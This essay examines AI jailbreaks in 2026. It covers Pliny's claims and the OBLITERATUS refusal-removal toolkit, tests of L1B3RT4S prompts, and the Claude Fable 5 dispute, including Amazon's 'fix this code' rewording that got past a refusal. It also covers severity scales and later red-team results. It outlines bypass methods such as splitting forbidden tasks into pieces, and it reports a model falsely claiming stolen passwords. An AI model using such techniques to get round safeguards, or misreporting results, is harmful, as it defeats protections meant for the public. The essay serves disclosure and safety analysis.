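Open-weight models are even harder to fix. Their developers publish the model itself for anyone to download and run, so a developer can improve the next version but can't change the copies people already have. Users can also go further than a jailbreak and alter a copy so that it no longer refuses requests. This used to take time and expertise. By May 2026 Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, listed more than 6,000 altered in this way, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*.

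Pliny has helped make this easier by releasing OBLITERATUS, a free toolkit for studying and removing a model's refusals. A blog post by @austegard.com, *The Persuasion Architecture of OBLITERATUS*, treats the project, whose slogan is about breaking chains and freeing the mind, mainly as an exercise in persuasion. Critics have more reason to worry about a toolkit like this than about most prompts, because no company can block it once someone has downloaded it.

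For an open-weight model, a private report can help the developer train a safer successor, and a public one can warn businesses to add their own classifier to the version they run. Neither stops someone who already has a copy and wants to misuse it. A private report is most worthwhile when the jailbreak affects a closed model much more capable than any that people can download, because the company can still fix the flaw.

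### What a screenshot proves

A screenshot shows that a model produced some text, but not whether the text is correct, dangerous or easy to find with a search engine. Many of Pliny's best-known demonstrations, such as the obscene lyrics from GPT-4o and Qwen, aren't presented as dangerous. The problem arises when other people repeat the word "jailbroken" without saying which safeguard failed, as Schneier on Security did with Fable 5.

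Failure First, an AI safety research project, extracted 149 of Pliny's prompts from the L1B3RT4S collection and added the same request to each, asking how to pick a lock. It tested 30 randomly chosen prompts on each of two open-weight models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Nemotron-3-Super. Another AI model graded the answers as full compliance, partial compliance or one of two kinds of refusal. DeepSeek complied fully 30% of the time and Nemotron 50%. Including partial answers, in which the model hedged but still gave something useful, the figures rose to 73% and 63%.

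The prompts do work, at least on these models. But lock picking is among the mildest forbidden requests, and Failure First didn't report how often the models answered it without a jailbreak, so nobody can tell how much of the success was due to the prompts. The grader judged whether a model complied, not whether its instructions would open a lock. Results from two open-weight models are also a poor guide to a product such as Claude Fable 5, which has safety classifiers around it.

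The harshest accusation of hype comes from a Reddit user who claims to work on model guardrails at a major cloud company. According to Daily News' *Reddit Post Criticizes Prominent AI Jailbreaker 'Pliny the Liberator' for Overhyped Exploits*, the user calls Pliny's work "slop" and argues that the methods are basic and outdated, that safety teams deal with them easily, and that the results are often invented code or information anyone could look up. The user also argues that sensational posts frighten the public and invite strict rules that would hurt open-source AI.

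Some of this is right. Failure First, which is much friendlier to Pliny, agrees that people have known about the main techniques for years. The complaint about invented answers is also plausible. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude sometimes claimed to have stolen passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery, so the professional hackers using it had to check everything. Readers of a screenshot likewise should not assume that the model's answer is accurate.

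The claim that safety teams easily handle these methods is harder to accept, given the record of Davies's team. Supporters also have a good answer to the complaint that the tricks are old. Failure First wrote, "The question is why they still work." An old trick that works on a new model is worse news for the vendor than a clever new one. Pliny also does not always exaggerate. The post about the bug in Anthropic's 2025 challenge, for example, was frank.

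The fear of heavy-handed regulation looked more reasonable after June 2026, when the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to Fable 5. But Katie Moussouris, a security expert quoted by Willison, traced the order to researchers who had asked the model to review code for security problems and fix it. If she is right, a dispute over what counts as a jailbreak contributed more to the restriction than any of Pliny's screenshots.

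Critics who make all of these charges have a consistency problem of their own. If Pliny's prompts are stale tricks that produce searchable facts and broken code, they can't help criminals much. But both complaints can be fair when they concern different parts of a post. For example, the rude song in a screenshot may be harmless even if the template that produced it is dangerous.

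## The Claude Fable 5 dispute of 2026 and the attempt to grade jailbreaks

### Pliny's post and Anthropic's answer

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which finds and exploits software flaws so well that the company gave it only to a small group of security partners through Project Glasswing. Fable 5 differs mainly in its strict safety classifiers. When they detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user sees a notice. The classifiers also screen for distillation, in which someone trains a rival model on Claude's answers. Anthropic deliberately made them overcautious and said they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions.

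Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement that an outside bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. One partner had also sent Fable 5 harmful hacking requests, some using 30 public jailbreak techniques, and the model had complied with none. But Anthropic added that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test, and that preventing such jailbreaks completely was probably impossible. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the institute had a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer tasks within days. So Anthropic knew of a serious jailbreak, which the institute had reported privately, before Pliny posted anything.

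On June 10 Pliny claimed on X to have "liberated" Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny described a method that used several AI agents and said it had produced useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny also posted screenshots and the model's purported system prompt. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* noted that Anthropic did not confirm the prompt was genuine.

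Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post did not show a jailbreak of Fable 5's safety systems. Its spokesperson said Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing despite its refusals, which is possible with nearly every language model and leaves the separate classifiers intact. The company also said that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. It said it had reviewed recent usage and found no evidence that anyone had got past the safeguards to produce something truly dangerous.

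Outsiders could check only part of this. Anyone with the right expertise could compare a legible screenshot with public sources. The launch announcement also showed that the classifiers did not cover psychological manipulation, so an answer about it was no evidence that they had failed. The chemistry and cybersecurity outputs mattered more. Another model may plausibly have written some of them, since Fable 5 passes risky requests to Opus 4.8, but SecurityWeek did not report which outputs Anthropic meant or how it knew. Nobody outside Anthropic could repeat the usage review, because the company holds the logs. It keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, partly to study new jailbreaks.

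Part of the argument was about the word "jailbreak". Anthropic's reply reserved it for techniques that beat the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. In the ordinary sense, getting a model to answer a question it was trained to refuse is a jailbreak, even if the answer is harmless. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) came closer to that usage. It distinguished minor jailbreaks, which unblock something unlikely to be harmful, from narrow harmful ones and universal ones, and classed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then as minor. If Anthropic was right about the outputs, "minor jailbreak" describes what Pliny demonstrated more fairly than "not a jailbreak" or "liberated".

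### What took Fable 5 offline

On June 12, two days after Pliny's post, the US Commerce Department placed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls. The order barred all foreign nationals from using them, including those in the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Willison, who had a script running to detect the shutdown, lost access at 9:59 p.m. Eastern time.

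Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, a post for the AI bug bounty programme 0DIN, called Pliny's viral jailbreak the proximate cause of the shutdown, but offered no evidence beyond the order of events.

The evidence points to Amazon rather than Pliny. Anthropic wrote that the order came after the government learned of a report in which Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards. According to news reports collected in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Once And Future Fable #2*, Amazon called administration officials on Thursday night to share its findings, and at least five other companies called that night or the next morning. David Sacks, giving what Mowshowitz took to be the administration's version, said that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had come forward with a jailbreak. That description fits Amazon, which has invested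 $13 billion in Anthropic, and does not fit Pliny. Neither Anthropic nor the administration blamed Pliny, which is strong evidence because they disagreed about almost everything else that week.

Amazon's role is still partly unclear. The company did not confirm that it had tested the model, and told the Washington Examiner only that governments often ask its advice on security risks (*Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*). The *Financial Times* reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised broad concerns about powerful models, but a White House official told *WIRED* that Jassy had called the Treasury secretary about Fable 5 specifically. Pliny's post may have made officials more nervous before those calls, but there is no good evidence that it did.

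The two sides also disagree about how the order came about. A senior White House official said the administration had begged Anthropic for hours to cooperate. A person close to Anthropic said the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the models and received no details of the threat. Mowshowitz thought that the order was absurd but that Anthropic should still have taken Fable 5 down while it contested the order, partly to set a precedent for when the government has a better reason.

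### "Fix this code"

Anthropic showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and helped write the international standards for disclosing software flaws. She said Anthropic was not paying her, according to an *Atlantic* article quoted by Willison (2026). She appears to have been the only outside expert to discuss the report publicly after reading it.

Moussouris described the experiment in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers took open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws, and asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to look for security problems in both. Fable 5 declined, but it complied when the researchers typed "fix this code" instead. After some more manual work, they turned the results into scripts that tested the repairs.

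She did not consider this a bypass of the guardrails. Programmers need to be able to ask for repairs and for tests that confirm them, and she thought no company could remove that ability without making its model worse at defending software. Fortune (2026) reported that she thought the technique was easy, but that the model's value to defenders outweighed the risk of attackers using it. Executives and researchers from Adobe, Zoom, Sophos and other companies signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, though most of them had not seen the report.

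Anthropic's account is slightly less favourable to the company than hers. Anthropic acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. But it said every other model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. It also said that several less capable models, among them OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws as Fable 5. If Anthropic is right, the technique gave an attacker nothing new in the cases Amazon tested.

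A defender of the order could reply that those cases are beside the point, because someone who gets Fable 5 to do one forbidden but harmless thing might use the same trick for something worse. In thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3*, Mowshowitz compared this worry to one about a bear that has left its cage and so far eaten only two flowers. He proposed a test using real, unpatched software in which Mythos had found an exploitable flaw that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. The test would be whether someone who did not know where to look could exploit the flaw with Fable 5 and the Amazon technique. Anthropic's published comparison is weaker evidence, because it shows that other models could match what Fable 5 did in the report but not how much further the technique could go. Anthropic does say that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos.

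Anthropic trained a new classifier anyway. By its account, the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The extra flagging partly bears out Moussouris's warning that a fix would make the model less useful for defence. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic said that researchers at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

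A rumour then spread that Pliny had forced a second withdrawal on July 2. It remains unconfirmed, and press coverage from the following week counts against it. Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026) reported on July 7 that the model was still available to subscribers and that Anthropic was about to start charging separately for it. The article contrasted this commercial decision with the government's order in June. Anthropic postponed the change after users complained.

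The Amazon report is awkward for both sides of the disclosure debate. Unlike Pliny, who posted a technique on X, the researchers reported theirs privately. Their report still led to the model being unavailable for nearly three weeks, because it reached officials who had no agreed way to judge how serious it was.

### How many old jailbreaks still worked

Hall's post is more useful for its test results than for its account of the shutdown. 0DIN keeps a catalogue of known jailbreaks and tests them all on each new model as soon as it comes out. It found that 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The drop suggests that Anthropic's newer safeguards stop a lot of recycled prompts.

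The figure for Fable 5 is provisional. Anthropic suspended access three days after the launch, which cut short 0DIN's testing, and Hall expected the number to rise once the model returned. Hall did not report how many jailbreaks the catalogue contains, so nobody can turn the counts into a success rate. Hall also did not report which forbidden requests 0DIN used or what counted as a success. Fable 5 can hand a conversation to Opus 4.8, and Hall did not specify which model gave each of the 11 successful answers.

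0DIN has a commercial interest in these results. It pays researchers for jailbreaks and sells a scanner that tests systems against known attacks, and Hall argued that companies should care less about one famous jailbreak and more about a catalogue like 0DIN's. However, 0DIN also stressed how much Anthropic had improved, which it would have been unlikely to do if it only wanted to frighten customers. The trend is probably real, but the 11 jailbreaks can't show how dangerous Fable 5 was, because a prompt that produces a rude poem would count the same as one that produces working malicious software.

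### Anthropic's severity scale

In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), for grading jailbreaks that unblock hacking abilities. It had begun the work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners so that companies and governments could discuss a jailbreak's severity in the same terms. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below.

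The level depends on four scores:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score is for output at the level of a human expert, or output that greatly speeds experts up, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only a single vulnerability scores zero.
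- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with AI models someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack, once they have it.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique in the first place.

The scorer starts with capability gain because a zero there ends the scoring, and the jailbreak gets CJS-0 however broad, easy or famous it is. Otherwise the scorer adds the four scores to get a provisional level. Anthropic can raise that level but not lower it. It might raise the level if the jailbreak has no quick fix or has already revealed a dangerous new flaw in widely used software.

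Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in a common piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw at that time would have been serious, assuming no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell and the attacker would gain nothing from having a model find it.

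The Amazon technique would score very low, perhaps zero, for capability gain if Anthropic's tests of weaker models were sound. Pliny's cybersecurity outputs would get CJS-0 if they gave no meaningful uplift, as Anthropic said. The scale does not cover the outputs on chemistry or psychological manipulation.

### The same jailbreak, reported or posted

Suppose a researcher spends months of specialist work finding a prompt that gets Fable 5 to write attack code that no other available model can write, then reports it to Anthropic in confidence. The prompt scores zero for discoverability, but it would get the full score if the researcher posted it on X instead. The other three scores would stay the same because the prompt is no more powerful, but the total would rise and might move the jailbreak into a higher band.

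If the prompt only got Fable 5 to find a flaw that ordinary scanners already detect, its capability gain would be zero. It would be rated CJS-0 whether the researcher told only Anthropic or posted it to a million followers, because publication raises a jailbreak's severity on this scale only if the jailbreak adds some capability.

The draft is less clear about how to score a jailbreak that is easy to find but that its finder keeps confidential. It gives the full discoverability score to a technique so obvious that it might as well be public, and zero to one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. "Fix this code" could qualify for either score. The full score seems more sensible, since millions of programmers might type those words without having heard of Amazon's report. With that score, a private report would not have lowered the jailbreak's severity. Supporters of public posting make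 the same point about techniques that other people are likely to find.

Anthropic would also be grading jailbreaks of its own product, and it benefits whenever it concludes that a rival's model could have done the same thing. Shortly before the draft appeared, CNAS proposed that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models from several companies and decide how the public should learn about it. CNAS's proposed scale also has four parts: how many requests a jailbreak works on, whether it survives long tasks, how dangerous the unlocked material is, and how widely people can obtain it. The last part distinguishes between publishing a technique and publishing the exact prompt, whereas Anthropic's draft gives full marks to any technique that is already public. CNAS's distinction would reward researchers who describe a weakness but withhold the text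 that a beginner could paste.

Security practitioners had reasons to welcome a common scale, even an imperfect one. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (CVSS is the standard severity score for software flaws) argued that organisations need such a measure to set priorities when they can never fully solve a problem. It noted that the software industry took two decades to learn this and that AI companies were now learning it in months.

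### System prompts and the new reporting programme

Anthropic's draft excludes techniques that get Claude to reveal its system prompt. The company does not regard them as a cybersecurity risk or try to prevent them, and it publishes its system prompts itself. The alleged system prompt that Pliny released in June would therefore not count towards the severity of the jailbreak, even if it was genuine.

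Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anthropic's ordinary security policy, the *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, excludes adversarial testing of models and directs people with jailbreaks to a separate email address. An earlier HackerOne bounty offered up to $25,000, but only for verified universal jailbreaks of a system that was not yet public. The new programme covers the released product, and the announcements do not limit it to universal jailbreaks. Anthropic said it was also setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

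The new programme gives someone with a narrow jailbreak a better alternative to posting it. But neither announcement mentions a reward or promises to publish the submissions, and Pliny declined to continue with Anthropic's 2025 challenge because of a disagreement over releasing data. The programme therefore changes little for people who post jailbreaks because they believe the public should have them.

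### Claude Fable 5.1

By the time Anthropic released Fable 5.1 later in 2026, it was describing jailbreaks by severity level. In the system card, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, the company wrote that it had not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak. That does not rule out jailbreaks at any of the lower levels. Anthropic gave the new model's classifiers a wider safety margin because the model was better at hacking, but said they would wrongly block fewer requests than Fable 5's classifiers had at launch.

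Outside testers had limited success against Fable 5.1. Trajectory Labs spent 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak or getting a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. Its most promising attempts split a forbidden task into pieces that the model would accept, an approach Pliny had described well before Fable 5 existed. Weaker models could also handle these pieces, so the attacker gained little from using the stronger one. In an automated test that gave the attacker 400 calls and let it go back and try again after a refusal, attacks succeeded 4.5% of the time against Fable 5.1, compared with 4.6% against Fable 5.
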